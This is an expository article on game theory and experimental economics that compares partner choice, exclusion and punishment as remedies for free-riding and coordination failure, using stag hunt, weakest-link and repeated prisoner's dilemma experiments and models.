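# Partner choice and punishment as remedies for free-riding and coordination failure in small groups

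## Two ways groups fail and two ways to respond

Partner choice and punishment are two ways people protect cooperation in small groups such as work crews, shared households and circles of traders. In partner choice, people decide whom to interact with by picking partners, refusing them, leaving them or shutting them out. Punishment keeps the group's membership the same and makes members worse off when they behave badly. Economists, biologists, psychologists and philosophers have studied both, mostly through games, which are small mathematical descriptions of what each person can do and what each gets as a result.

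Cooperation in groups breaks down in two ways. Sometimes members *free-ride*, benefiting from others' contributions without contributing themselves. At other times there is a *coordination failure*, in which everyone is willing to cooperate but each holds back in case the others do. The two can look identical from outside because the work does not get done in either case, but a remedy for one may do little for the other.

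### Free-riding

The usual laboratory model of free-riding is the *public goods game*. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot, keeping the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of how much each contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20.

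Suppose one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute theirs. The pot of 60 becomes 96, so everyone receives 24. The free-rider ends with 44 and each contributor with 24. Each token in the pot returns only 0.4 tokens to the person who gave it, although the group gets 1.6, so a player who wants only tokens should keep them all whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* points out that the prisoner's dilemma has one too.

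A single free-rider lowers the group's total earnings only from 128 tokens to 116, an *efficiency* (group earnings relative to full cooperation) of about 91%. The larger danger is that the other members, who are *conditional cooperators* (people who contribute if others do), notice and stop contributing. If nobody contributes, efficiency is 62.5%.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the two-person version of the free-rider problem. Each player can give up *c* to give the other *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. If both cooperate, each earns *b* − *c*. If both defect, each earns nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns *b* and the cooperator loses *c*. Each player therefore earns *c* more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

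### Coordination failure

The *stag hunt* takes its name from a passage in Rousseau in which a man leaves his post in a deer hunt to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigned payoffs to the story. Two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

In the stag hunt, a player whose partner hunts the stag gains nothing by chasing the hare, which yields 3 instead of 4. Joint stag hunting is therefore an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. Joint hare hunting is also an equilibrium, safe but worse for both. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, played once, have only one equilibrium, in which nobody cooperates. The real difference between the two failures is that a fully cooperating group in a stag hunt needs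 no enforcement to keep cooperating, whereas every member of a public goods game always has a reason to stop contributing.

If *p* is the chance that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is worth choosing only if *p* is at least 75%. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, use a related measure, the "basin of attraction" of stag. This is the largest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still the best choice, here 25%. When the basin is below one half, hare is "risk dominant", meaning that it is the better choice for someone who thinks the partner equally likely to do either. They pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants and found more stag hunting where the basin was larger. The 75% figure is a good measure of how risky the hunt is, but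 it poorly predicts what any one pair will do. Among versions of the game with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of people choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%.

Group size makes the risk much worse. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow while a thousand cannot, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt in which the problem of trust multiplies with every person the project needs. Take six hunters who must all turn up. Each has five partners, and if their decisions are independent the chance that all five come is *p*⁵. Setting 4*p*⁵ equal to 3 gives a *p* of about 94%. A hunter who is only 75% sure of each partner has a 24% chance of a full party, so the stag is worth about 0.95 to them, against a certain 3. (The weakest-link game, a group stag hunt with several effort levels in which the lowest effort sets everyone's benefit, has the same difficulty.)

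### How repetition turns a dilemma into a stag hunt

Most small groups meet more than once, which makes the two problems harder to tell apart. Skyrms works through a case with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, adding 2 to every payoff to keep the numbers positive. After each round there is a 60% chance of another. Players can either always defect or play "trigger", which means cooperating until the partner defects and defecting from then on. The expected totals over the whole relationship are as follows.

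| Own strategy | Partner plays trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

A player does better by playing trigger against a trigger player (7.5 versus 7) and by defecting against a constant defector (5 versus 4). The repeated game now has the structure of a stag hunt, with two equilibria. Mutual trigger play gives both players more but is riskier than mutual defection. The game takes this form once the chance of another round exceeds *c*/*b*, in this case one half. Below that, it is still a prisoner's dilemma.

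The chance of another round, *w*, also determines how confident a cooperator must be in the partner. Playing trigger is worthwhile when the probability that the partner plays it too is at least *c*(1 − *w*) / [*w*(*b* − *c*)]. With these payoffs, that threshold is 67% when *w* is 0.6 and 11% when *w* is 0.9. When another round is very likely, cooperating with a stranger can therefore be worth trying even if the stranger probably won't reciprocate. This does not guarantee that anyone will try, and Skyrms stresses that repetition changes the form of the problem without removing it.

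Reducing the repeated prisoner's dilemma to two strategies leaves out disagreement over the terms of cooperation. Demski points out in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* that the repeated game has many good equilibria, some better for one player and some for the other. Players who all want to cooperate may still hold out for different terms and end up in permanent mutual defection, a conflict that doesn't arise in a stag hunt with equal shares.

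Even so, the two-strategy version predicts a fair amount of behaviour. In a 2018 survey of laboratory experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that most people do not cooperate merely because cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains sensible under considerable doubt about the partner. Earlier researchers had found hardly any personal traits that separate those who try to cooperate in repeated games from those who do not, but *Coordination and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2025) reports that people who play stag in a simple stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated games. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that these people are less put off by uncertainty about what others will do. The finding is a correlation, so a generally favourable view of other people might also produce it, but under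 either explanation some of the apparent selfishness in repeated dilemmas is probably caution.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to larger groups and compared two assumptions about how people judge several partners. If people expect the others to all cooperate or all defect, group size should make no difference. If they judge each partner independently, as in the calculation with six hunters, more players should make cooperation harder to reach. Independent judgement fitted longer-run behaviour better. In one setting, steady cooperation rose from below 1% to 80% when the experimenters let participants exchange free-form messages before play. When they changed the payoffs so that cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, messages did not produce it. Talk can therefore reduce doubt about whether others will cooperate, but it is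 much weaker against a temptation to cheat.

### Partner choice, partner control and norm enforcement

Where talk is not enough, people can try to influence their partner or find a new one. *Partner control* means influencing a partner one stays with, by rewarding, punishing or withholding cooperation. Examples are the trigger strategy and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) compares withholding benefits to a strike, in which neither side gets anything from the relationship until the offender gives in. Biologists first studied cooperation almost entirely in this form, using what *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) calls "partner control models without outside options". In these models, two individuals are forced together and can only respond to a bad partner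 in kind.

An *outside option* is what a person can expect after leaving the present partner or group. When good outside options exist, Arai and colleagues argue, reforming a bad partner has an opportunity cost, because each round spent on strike could have been spent with someone better. They add that the better partner must also be willing to have you. A person whom nobody else wants has no outside option, even if many cooperative people live nearby.

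Partner control is harder to target in groups than in pairs. Withholding cooperation in a pair hurts only the partner who defected, but in a public goods game it also hurts the members who contributed, because everyone shares a smaller pot. To discipline one member without harming the rest, a group needs a sanction that targets individuals. Experimenters usually provide *peer punishment*, in which a player pays to reduce another member's earnings. This creates a second temptation to free-ride, since members can leave the cost of punishing to others.

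*Norm enforcement* is broader than partner control. It means sanctioning people who break a shared rule, and those who do the sanctioning need not have been harmed. Suppose one tenant never cleans a shared kitchen. A flatmate she has let down exercises partner control if he stops cooking for her, and partner choice if he moves out. A tenant from another floor who never uses that kitchen but fines her under the house rules is enforcing a norm. Partner control requires only a grievance and a continuing relationship, while the fine requires agreement on what the rule is and who may apply it.

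An observer often cannot tell these processes apart, whether in the wild or in a village. Many group-living animals give the most help to those who help them most. Schino and Aureli (2017), in *Reciprocity in group-living animals*, argue that this pattern results from partner control and partner choice together, and that much of the debate about reciprocity comes from treating it as a single process.

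### Three routes by which partner choice can work

Partner choice itself covers three mechanisms: sorting, the threat of losing partners, and competition to be chosen. They need different conditions.

*Sorting* changes who meets whom and does not have to change anyone's character. Its effect depends on *assortment*, the degree to which cooperators meet each other more often than they would under random matching. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose cooperators meet other cooperators in a share *x* of their encounters and defectors meet cooperators in a share *y*. On average, cooperators earn *bx* − *c* and defectors earn *by*, so cooperators earn more only if *x* − *y* is greater than *c*/*b*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the gap must exceed 50 percentage points. Under random matching the gap is zero, so defectors always earn more.

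Sorting is easier in the stag hunt, because hare hunters gain nothing from meeting stag hunters and have no reason to seek them out. Skyrms describes a model he built with Robin Pemantle, in which a few stag hunters and hare hunters start by meeting at random and each becomes more likely to seek out partners with whom they have done well before. Stag hunters learn to meet other stag hunters. If members also occasionally copy the most successful person in the group, and contacts change faster than habits, the hare hunters gradually become stag hunters. If habits change quickly relative to contacts, the group may settle on hare instead. In models with fixed or random matching, by contrast, small random errors leave a population hunting hare nearly all the time, and it gets there faster when players sit in a circle and deal only with their neighbours.

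*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) gives a more general theoretical result. It shows that agents who want above all to be matched with their own type, and who then try to maximise joint earnings, can prevail in the long run whatever the underlying game. Matching with their own type addresses free-riding by protecting these agents from exploitation, and stable partner choice addresses coordination failure by helping to select the efficient equilibrium. These results depend on agents of the same type finding each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors have a strong incentive to prevent this, so cooperators must be able to recognise them and turn them away.

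*The threat of losing partners* can deter people who would otherwise defect. A defector gets *b* once, then the partner leaves and the defector gets the outside option, worth *v* per round. Cooperating is better if *w*(*b* − *v*) is at least *c*. When *v* is zero, this is the same condition as for the trigger strategy, so leaving for good deters exactly as much as refusing to cooperate for good. The threat fails when *v* is high. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and a 90% chance of another round, that means more than about 0.89 per round, compared with 1 from steady cooperation. A defector who finds a new victim every round earns 2. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, warn that partner switching can make cheating more effective by letting cheats quickly exploit one partner after another, unless cheats are easy to detect or switching is costly. Easy exit therefore also helps defectors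 if their bad record does not follow them.

*Competition to be chosen* can raise cooperation even where nobody has defected. Someone who threatens to leave can demand only what they could get elsewhere, but when several people want the same partner, each has a reason to offer more than the others. Hammerstein and Noë call this "competitive altruism", a term from the biologist Gilbert Roberts. Barclay (2013), in *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans*, stresses that observers judge people's generosity relative to that of their rivals. People may therefore help when no one needs help, and they may also attack or suppress the helpfulness of others, because getting a rival to give less is as useful as giving more themselves. Competition has these effects only when generosity is visible and there is a partner worth competing for.

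### Exclusion

*Exclusion* means refusing to interact with someone or removing them from a group, and it is called *expulsion* when the group decides on the removal. Exclusion has features of both partner choice and punishment. The person who leaves or refuses is choosing their company, but for the other person, as Hammerstein and Noë observe, desertion has much the same effect as defection by a partner who stays. Hobbes relied on exclusion when he answered the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break agreements, that no society would knowingly take such a man in.

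Researchers do not draw the line between partner choice and punishment consistently. When a legume eliminates unproductive bacteria from its roots, biologists speak of "sanctions", but Hammerstein and Noë class this as partner choice. Arai and colleagues count some strategies that abandon defectors as sanctions. In *To Punish or to Leave* (2015), Martin and Cushman separate the two by purpose. They say punishment aims to modify behaviour, while ostracism aims to avoid further dealings. This works well for clear cases but badly for a suspension, which stops dealings temporarily in order to change behaviour. Whether the relationship continues is easier to observe than a person's purpose. Although exclusion may hurt as much as any fine, by that test it is partner choice.

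Suppose the three contributors in the public goods game expel the free-rider who was earning 44. That player keeps 20 tokens but gets no share of the pot, a loss of 24 that nobody has paid to inflict. Whether the contributors gain depends on the kind of good. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 and three people now divide the proceeds, each contributor's earnings rise from 24 to 32. If an extra user does not diminish the good, so that every token still yields 0.4 to each member, the contributors earn 24 with or without the free-rider. Expulsion can then benefit them only through its effect on what the remaining members, or the expelled one, do next.

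## Choosing partners in stag hunt and weakest-link experiments

Exclusion addresses coordination failure more directly than it addresses free-riding. If group members hold back because one of them might let the others down, they can remove the doubt by leaving that person out. How well this works depends on what the excluded person does next and on whether anyone is willing to exclude them, since a smaller group often earns less.

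### The weakest-link game

In a weakest-link game, the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's benefit. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, trace the game to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 imagined a flat island where each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. If the sea gets over the lowest dike, it floods the whole island. Airport ground crews face the same problem, because the plane cannot leave until the slowest team has finished.

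Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the laboratory version on which many later experiments build. Each player picks an effort from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others are picking, and earns

20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort) + 60 points.

The table gives the earnings for three of the seven effort levels.

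| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 130 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | – | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | – | – | 70 |

Nobody gains by working harder than the least active member or by working less than everyone else, so the game has seven equilibria, one for each effort level the whole group could settle on. The best equilibrium gives each player 130 points and the worst gives 70.

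If only efforts 7 and 1 are possible, effort 7 is worth choosing when the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. In a pair, a player must be just over 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. With seven others who decide independently, the player must be about 91% sure of each one, and with 23 others, about 97%.

In laboratory experiments, pairs often settle on high effort, while groups of 14 to 16 quickly fall to the lowest level. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes such regularities to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other players will do. According to Riedl and colleagues, making high effort cheaper or more rewarding improved coordination in groups of four, though not to full efficiency. Communication and leadership worked reliably only in very small groups. Hardly any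 fixed group with more than seven members stayed at the best outcome.

### Adding the right to refuse a partner

Riedl and colleagues kept the payoffs and changed who interacts with whom. In each round, players chose an effort and at the same time marked the members with whom they wanted to interact. Two players interacted only if each had proposed it to the other. A player's earnings were

In a weakest-link game with partner choice, each player earns (number of partners ÷ number of other members) × [20 × (lowest effort among the player and their partners) − 10 × (own effort) + 60].

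The participants, mostly business and economics students in Maastricht, played for 30 rounds in groups of 8 or 24. A player with no partners earned nothing, and players had to put in the same effort with all their partners. Each player was identified by a fixed letter, and everyone could look up every member's past choices. In comparison groups of the same sizes, everyone had to interact with everyone else.

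If seven players in a group of 8 choose effort 7 and one chooses 1, each of the seven earns 10. A player who excludes the low-effort member keeps six of seven possible partners, all at effort 7, and earns 6/7 of 130, or about 111. If the low-effort member had chosen 6, excluding them would still raise the player's earnings slightly, from 110 to about 111.

A player who joins everyone else at effort 1 earns 70. Choosing effort 7 and excluding those who choose less earns more than this if at least four of the other seven members also choose 7, because 4/7 of 130 is about 74. With only three such partners, the player earns 56. In a group of 24, the player needs 13 partners out of 23. With partner choice, therefore, only slightly more than half of the others need to work hard, instead of all of them, and this share barely changes with group size. Players still have to find out who the hard workers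 are, which usually takes a round or two of low earnings.

Ten groups of 8 played with partner choice and eight groups played without it. Average effort in the first round was similar, at 5.99 with partner choice and 5.66 without it. Without partner choice, the share of players choosing an effort of 7 fell from 64% to about 30%, and from round 19 the lowest effort was the most common choice. With partner choice, that share rose from about 60% and was mostly above 96% from the fourth round. Over all 30 rounds, average effort was 6.85 with partner choice and 4.00 without it.

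Few of the fixed groups were close to the average of 4.00. Three of the eight coordinated on effort 7 between rounds 13 and 24, one reached a minimum of 3 towards the end, and the other four fell towards 1. So a fixed group of 8 can succeed, but it needs luck in its early rounds. With partner choice, nine of the ten groups reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds, and in the tenth the average effort stayed at 6 or above from then on.

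Groups lose earnings while members are excluded, so high effort alone would not show that choice made them better off. With full coordination, a group of 8 would have earned 1,040 points per round. Groups with choice averaged 913 points (88% efficiency), and fixed groups averaged 630 (61%). The gains from choice therefore exceeded the earnings lost to exclusion well before the 30 rounds ended.

### Who excluded whom

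Riedl and colleagues then looked at every pair of players over three successive rounds. They compared the two players' efforts in the first round, checked whether one excluded the other in the second, and looked at the excluded player's choice in the third.

| Effort of the player at risk of exclusion | Exclusion rate | Raised effort after exclusion | Still proposed to the excluder |
|---|---|---|---|
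| At least as high as the potential excluder's | 0.6% | 14% | 82% |
| Lower, but not the lowest among the potential excluder's partners | 23.6% | 81% | 86% |
| Lower, and the lowest among those partners | 38.5% | 72% | 90% |

The 38.5% rate refers to a single partner. Someone with seven harder-working partners, each acting independently at that rate, would have a 97% chance of losing at least one. At effort 1, a player loses 10 of 70 points for each lost partner. Most low-effort players responded by working harder and continuing to propose to the people who had shut them out.

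Players sometimes excluded others who had not worked less than they had. The 0.6% rate in the first row covers so many pairs that it amounts to 89 exclusions, compared with 126 exclusions of players who had worked less than their excluder. Some of the 89 may have been mistakes or retaliation. They did little harm to cooperation, since 83% of these excluded players did not change their effort.

It is harder to say how much exclusion contributed to the rise in effort. Too few low-effort players avoided exclusion for a proper comparison, and some people at effort 1 might have raised their effort anyway after seeing what the others were doing. The fixed groups give indirect evidence against this explanation, because their members also saw everyone's past effort, and low effort usually led others to reduce theirs.

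In 51.8% of the cases in which a player dropped at least one partner, doing so lowered that player's own earnings in the short run. This can happen when another low-effort partner remains. A player at effort 7 with two partners at effort 1 earns 10 points, but earns 8.6 after dropping only one of them. The excluded player loses 10 points, about seven times as much as the excluder, so exclusion here works mainly as a sanction. Dropping both raises the excluder's earnings to 93 points because it protects the excluder from the partners who were holding effort down.

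### Groups of 24

The gap was wider in the groups of 24, where average effort was 6.83 with partner choice and 1.78 without it. All three fixed groups had a minimum effort of 1 in every round. With partner choice, at least 98.6% of players chose effort 7 in each round from round 9 until the last, when the share dropped to about 90%.

The large groups needed more exclusion than the smaller ones to reach that point. The share of possible pairs that interacted fell from 88% in the first round to 59% in the third, then rose to at least 97% from round 11. Over the whole experiment, efficiency was 78% with partner choice and 48% without it, but total earnings exceeded those in the fixed groups only from round 6. A large group that dissolved after four or five rounds might therefore have gained nothing from being able to choose partners.

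One member of one group repeatedly went back to low effort. The others became less and less willing to deal with this player, and some eventually stopped permanently. The player received an average of 5 of 23 possible proposals per round, compared with 21 for everyone else. The others could maintain high effort without reforming this player. With only three groups in each condition, the result for groups of 24 rests more on the size and consistency of the difference between conditions than on statistical tests.

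A few players in groups of both sizes lowered their effort near the end, even though a player who drops from 7 to 6 while all the others stay at 7 earns 120 instead of 130. Perhaps they expected others to slack once no one could be excluded anymore. If so, the threat of exclusion had sustained players' confidence in each other long after exclusions became rare.

### A stag hunt in groups of six

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2021), in *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem*, tested free partner choice in a stag hunt. They divided 108 students into 18 groups of six, and half of the groups could choose their partners freely. Each member chose either the efficient action (stag) or the safe one (hare) and played it against every partner. Two stag hunters earned 95 each, and two safe players earned 75 each. When a stag hunter met a safe player,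 the stag hunter earned 5 and the safe player 90. As in the weakest-link experiment, both players had to consent to an interaction, two players who did not interact earned nothing from each other, and the game lasted 30 rounds.

These payoffs make stag very risky. Hunting stag is the better choice only if a player expects each partner to hunt stag with a probability above 93%, compared with 75% in Skyrms's version. In practice, all five partners must hunt stag, in which case a player earns 475 from stag and 450 from the safe action. If one of the five plays safe, stag earns 385 and the safe action 435.

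Over the 30 rounds, both players hunted stag in 72% of possible pairings with partner choice and 33% without it. Both played safe in 12% of possible pairings with partner choice and 54% without it. In the first round, both players hunted stag in 41% of pairings with partner choice and 33% without it, which was not a significant difference. Mismatched pairs then became rarer in both conditions, giving way to pairs of stag hunters when people could choose partners and pairs of safe players when they could not.

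Riedl and colleagues report that the welfare gain in the last ten rounds was 2.5 times as high with partner choice as without it. This gain means earnings above what everyone would get by playing safe. Total earnings differed much less (see the efficiency figures below).

| Rounds | With partner choice | Without partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 76% | 79% |
| 11–20 | 89% | 83% |
| 21–30 | 92% | 84% |

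Total earnings were about 10% higher with partner choice in the last ten rounds, but only about 4% higher over the whole game. When everyone plays safe, groups already achieve 79% efficiency in this stag hunt, compared with 54% in the weakest-link game, so there was less to gain from solving the coordination problem. The early exclusions also cost more at first than they brought in.

Only 7% of possible interactions did not take place. Stag hunters excluded players who had chosen the safe action in the previous round 23% of the time, and other stag hunters less than 0.2% of the time. Safe players excluded almost nobody. Among players who had played safe, 51% switched to stag after being excluded, compared with 16% of those who had not been excluded. Inclusion made no such difference.

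The gap between 51% and 16% probably overstates the effect of exclusion. Safe players hardly ever exclude anyone, so a safe player who keeps all their partners is more likely to be among other safe players, where switching to stag would be a mistake. A player who has just been excluded has usually met at least one stag hunter.

### Protection and punishment

In this stag hunt, a stag hunter who refuses to play with someone who chooses the safe option gives up 5 points and takes 90 from that person. The other person therefore loses 18 points for each point the stag hunter gives up, compared with 3 in many experiments on peer punishment. Exclusion is a very efficient sanction here, although formally the excluder only declines to play.

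Exclusion offers little immediate protection, however. A stag hunter with four partners who hunt stag and one who plays safe earns 385 points that round by keeping all five, 380 by cutting the safe player, and 435 by switching to the safe action. Exclusion increases earnings only if the excluded member comes back as a stag hunter, after which the player earns 475 per round. Compared with playing safe in an otherwise unchanged group, the excluder then loses 55 points once and gains 40 in each later round.

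Players have a stronger reason to protect themselves in the weakest-link game, where excluding a single member at effort 1 immediately raises a hard worker's earnings from 10 to 111, even if the excluded member never changes their behavior. Judged strictly by motive, one of these exclusions is punishment and the other is avoidance, but both use the same move under the same rules. Most exclusions were also temporary, with members returning once they had shown that they would cooperate.

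If exclusion helps only because it penalizes the excluded player, a group might get the same result from fines and keep everyone together. *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), the published version of the weakest-link study, reports that partner choice still improved efficiency when exclusion did not materially affect the excluded player. A financial penalty is therefore not necessary. Hard workers may benefit because they can keep working without depending on someone who does not. Exclusion might also embarrass people or show them what the others expect, and both effects would remain without the financial loss.

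The 2016 finding does not settle the question for the stag hunt, where exclusion gives the excluder no immediate gain. Riedl and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from punishment and how much from reduced uncertainty. They also say partner choice might fail if hunting stag alone brought a very large loss, because people might stay out of the game altogether, or if refusing a partner cost far more than any bad interaction, because people might never refuse.

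### Why theorists expected the safe outcome

Riedl and colleagues' benchmark prediction was that partner choice would not help in the weakest-link game. In theory, choice makes the problem harder because it adds many equilibria. A group can split into cliques, each with its own effort level, and no one gains by changing their choice alone. To narrow down the equilibria, theorists often ask which outcomes are *stochastically stable*. They imagine players who nearly always choose the best reply to what others did last time but occasionally make a mistake. As mistakes become very rare, the group spends almost all its time in the stochastically stable outcomes, which are the hardest to leave by mistake.

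In the 2021 stag hunt with a fixed group of six, if everyone is hunting stag, one player's mistaken switch to the safe action is enough to make safety the best reply for the other five. If everyone is playing safe, five players must switch to stag by mistake before stag becomes the sixth player's best reply. Only the safe outcome is stochastically stable, because it takes more mistakes to leave it than to leave the stag outcome.

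Watts and Jackson (2001), in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, extended this reasoning to people who choose their partners. In each period of their model, one pair may form or cut a link and one player may change action. Players base both decisions only on immediate earnings, given what everyone did before. If even a mismatched pair earns something, nobody wants to cut a link, so the group becomes fully connected and settles on the safe outcome, as a fixed group would. The 2021 stag hunt has payoffs of this kind, since a stag hunter with a safe partner still earns 5. In the weakest-link game, dropping a low-effort partner can raise a player's earnings immediately, but Riedl and colleagues prove that the only stochastically stable outcome is also the safe one, in which everyone interacts and chooses the lowest effort.

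Watts and Jackson's prediction changes if a mismatch causes a loss. Suppose two members of a safe group switch to stag by mistake. The others cut them off, so the two deal mainly with each other and have no reason to switch back. Further mistakes can add members to the new cluster one at a time. Watts and Jackson show that both outcomes can then be stochastically stable, provided a single safe player is not enough to make everyone else play safe. In the 2021 game one safe player is enough, so a small loss from mismatches would not by itself have changed the prediction.

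Participants often gave up money in the current round by refusing partners, which such models rule out, and many of the people they refused changed their behaviour. Players who look one step ahead, or who dislike being let down, can sustain an outcome that players who consider only immediate earnings would lose. The experiments do not refute stochastic stability as a long-run result, because it describes what happens after a great many mistakes, and 30 rounds may be too few. But small groups rarely last for thousands of rounds, and over shorter periods their starting point matters a great deal. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, reports that stag is the most common first choice in a series of experiments. With random matching, groups later settle on stag or hare depending on how many stag hunters they began with.

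### Learning whom to visit

The model in Skyrms and Pemantle's *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* gives a more favourable prediction without assuming that hunters have any foresight. Each hunter starts with a weight of 1 for every other member of the group. In each round, a hunter visits one other member, with a probability proportional to that member's weight. The two then play a stag hunt in which each gets 1 if both hunt stag, 0.75 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Each adds their payoff to their weight for the other.

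When a stag hunter visits a hare hunter, the weight for that hare hunter stays at 1, while the weights for fellow stag hunters keep growing. In a group of ten with five stag hunters, the chance that a given stag hunter's first visit is to another stag hunter is 4 in 9, or 44%. After one such visit, the chance rises to 5 in 10, and in the long run it approaches certainty.

Skyrms and Pemantle prove that hare hunters also end up visiting only each other, even though a hare hunter earns the same from anybody. This happens because hosts learn as well as visitors. Once stag hunters stop visiting hare hunters, a hare hunter receives visits only from other hare hunters. Each visit adds to the host's weight for the visitor, so hare hunters come to favor one another.

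Skyrms and Pemantle also simulated 1,000 rounds in which hunters could switch to the previous round's most successful action. All members ended up hunting stag in 22% of runs when the chance of switching was 10% each round, and in 71% when it was 1%. When the starting weights were 1,000 instead of 1, fewer than 1% of runs ended in stag hunting at either rate. With weights this large, one good hunt changes the probability of a repeat visit by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so hunters give up on stag long before they learn to visit other stag hunters.

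The outcome also depends on how people revise their actions. Skyrms describes a variant in which hunters respond only to the last partner they met instead of copying the most successful member of the group. If they learn quickly whom to meet, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who never interact. The hare hunters then keep hunting hare, because to switch they would need to see what the more successful stag hunters are doing.

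The laboratory groups reached the good outcome differently. In the 2021 experiment, 86% of possible interactions took place in the first round, and the average member had at least 3.9 partners out of five in every later round. Stag hunters kept nearly everyone as partners rather than gradually withdrawing into a circle of their own. They briefly shut out some safe players and took them back once they switched to stag. The model explains how cooperators can come together when nobody can refuse a visit or foresee its effects, but people in the experiment could do both and needed much less sorting.

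### Slow growth and flexible networks

Groups can also avoid the weakest-link problem by starting small and growing slowly, so that members build confidence before the group is large enough to undermine it. In a 2006 experiment, Roberto Weber began with pairs, which coordinate easily, and gradually added members. According to Riedl and colleagues, groups of up to nine reliably did better than the lowest effort but rarely reached full efficiency, while about a third of groups of twelve reached it at times.

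Slow growth requires someone to control when new members join, whereas each member can decide individually whom to exclude. Slow growth also offers no obvious remedy if a newcomer brings the group down to low effort. However, it does not require anyone to exclude a colleague, so it is useful for a work team whose members cannot refuse to work with each other but whose manager decides when to hire. With partner choice, groups of 8 and even 24 could start at full size and correct coordination failures afterwards.

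Partner choice in these experiments was unusually easy because every player could reconsider every partner in every round. Riyanto and Teh (2020), in *Highly flexible neighborhood promotes efficient coordination*, let players do this only occasionally and varied how often. More frequent opportunities significantly improved coordination in groups that began as a circle, with each member linked to neighbours. These opportunities helped high-effort players match with one another, the kind of assortment found in Skyrms and Pemantle's model.

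The improvement was limited in groups that began as a star, with one central member linked to all the others. Flexible links helped high-effort players find each other there too, but they also made the network less centralised and weakened the central player's ability to coordinate the group. Watts and Jackson's analysis of fixed networks suggests that the central position is valuable because the outer members of a star respond only to the centre, so if the centre switches to the efficient action, the rest will follow. The centre can just as easily lead everyone back to the safe action. A group with a dependable organiser may therefore gain less from free choice of partners than a group without one.

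Riedl and colleagues think that being able to exclude and readmit members one by one may be important to their results. Outside the laboratory, people often cannot drop one person and keep the rest. A tenant who moves house to escape one bad neighbour also leaves the good ones. In the 2021 experiment, members could also see everyone's record, including the records of people they had not interacted with. In the 2016 study, however, the weakest-link result held when the experimenters changed what players could see.

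The excluded players also had an incentive to switch to stag and keep choosing it. They earned nothing while alone, and once they had joined a group of stag hunters they could not gain by going back to hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a defector gains by exploiting each new cooperative partner. Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt, but in most cases it collapsed well before the end of the dilemma experiment that Riedl and colleagues consider closest to theirs. People in that experiment also chose partners and knew which round would be the last.

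## Leaving a defector in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

If people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can leave whenever they like, they can escape a defector, but the defector can also leave and start again with someone who suspects nothing.

### Strangers who can leave at any time

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) combines both effects in one model. A large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by *b*. After every round, the pair separates with probability 1 − δ for reasons unrelated to the game, such as one player moving away. Either player can also choose to leave. Players without a partner enter a *matching pool*, where new pairs form at random before the next round.

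Players find a new partner immediately and lose no payoff by searching. They know nothing about a new partner's past, including any defections. The symbol δ has the same role as *w*, the chance of another round in an ordinary repeated game. When δ is 0.8, a pair lasts five rounds on average if neither player chooses to leave.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, earlier studied a similar model with workers and borrowers in mind. A worker can shirk, quit and find an employer who never hears about it. A borrower can default and move to a city where lenders don't know their credit history.

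### Why partnerships start with defection

If everyone cooperates from the first round, a newcomer can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner. This "defect-and-run" strategy earns *b* in every round, while everyone else earns at most *b* − 1. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that the model therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the start of each new partnership, however long partnerships last. This rules out equilibria in which everyone plays tit-for-tat or everyone plays the trigger strategy, because both strategies start by cooperating.

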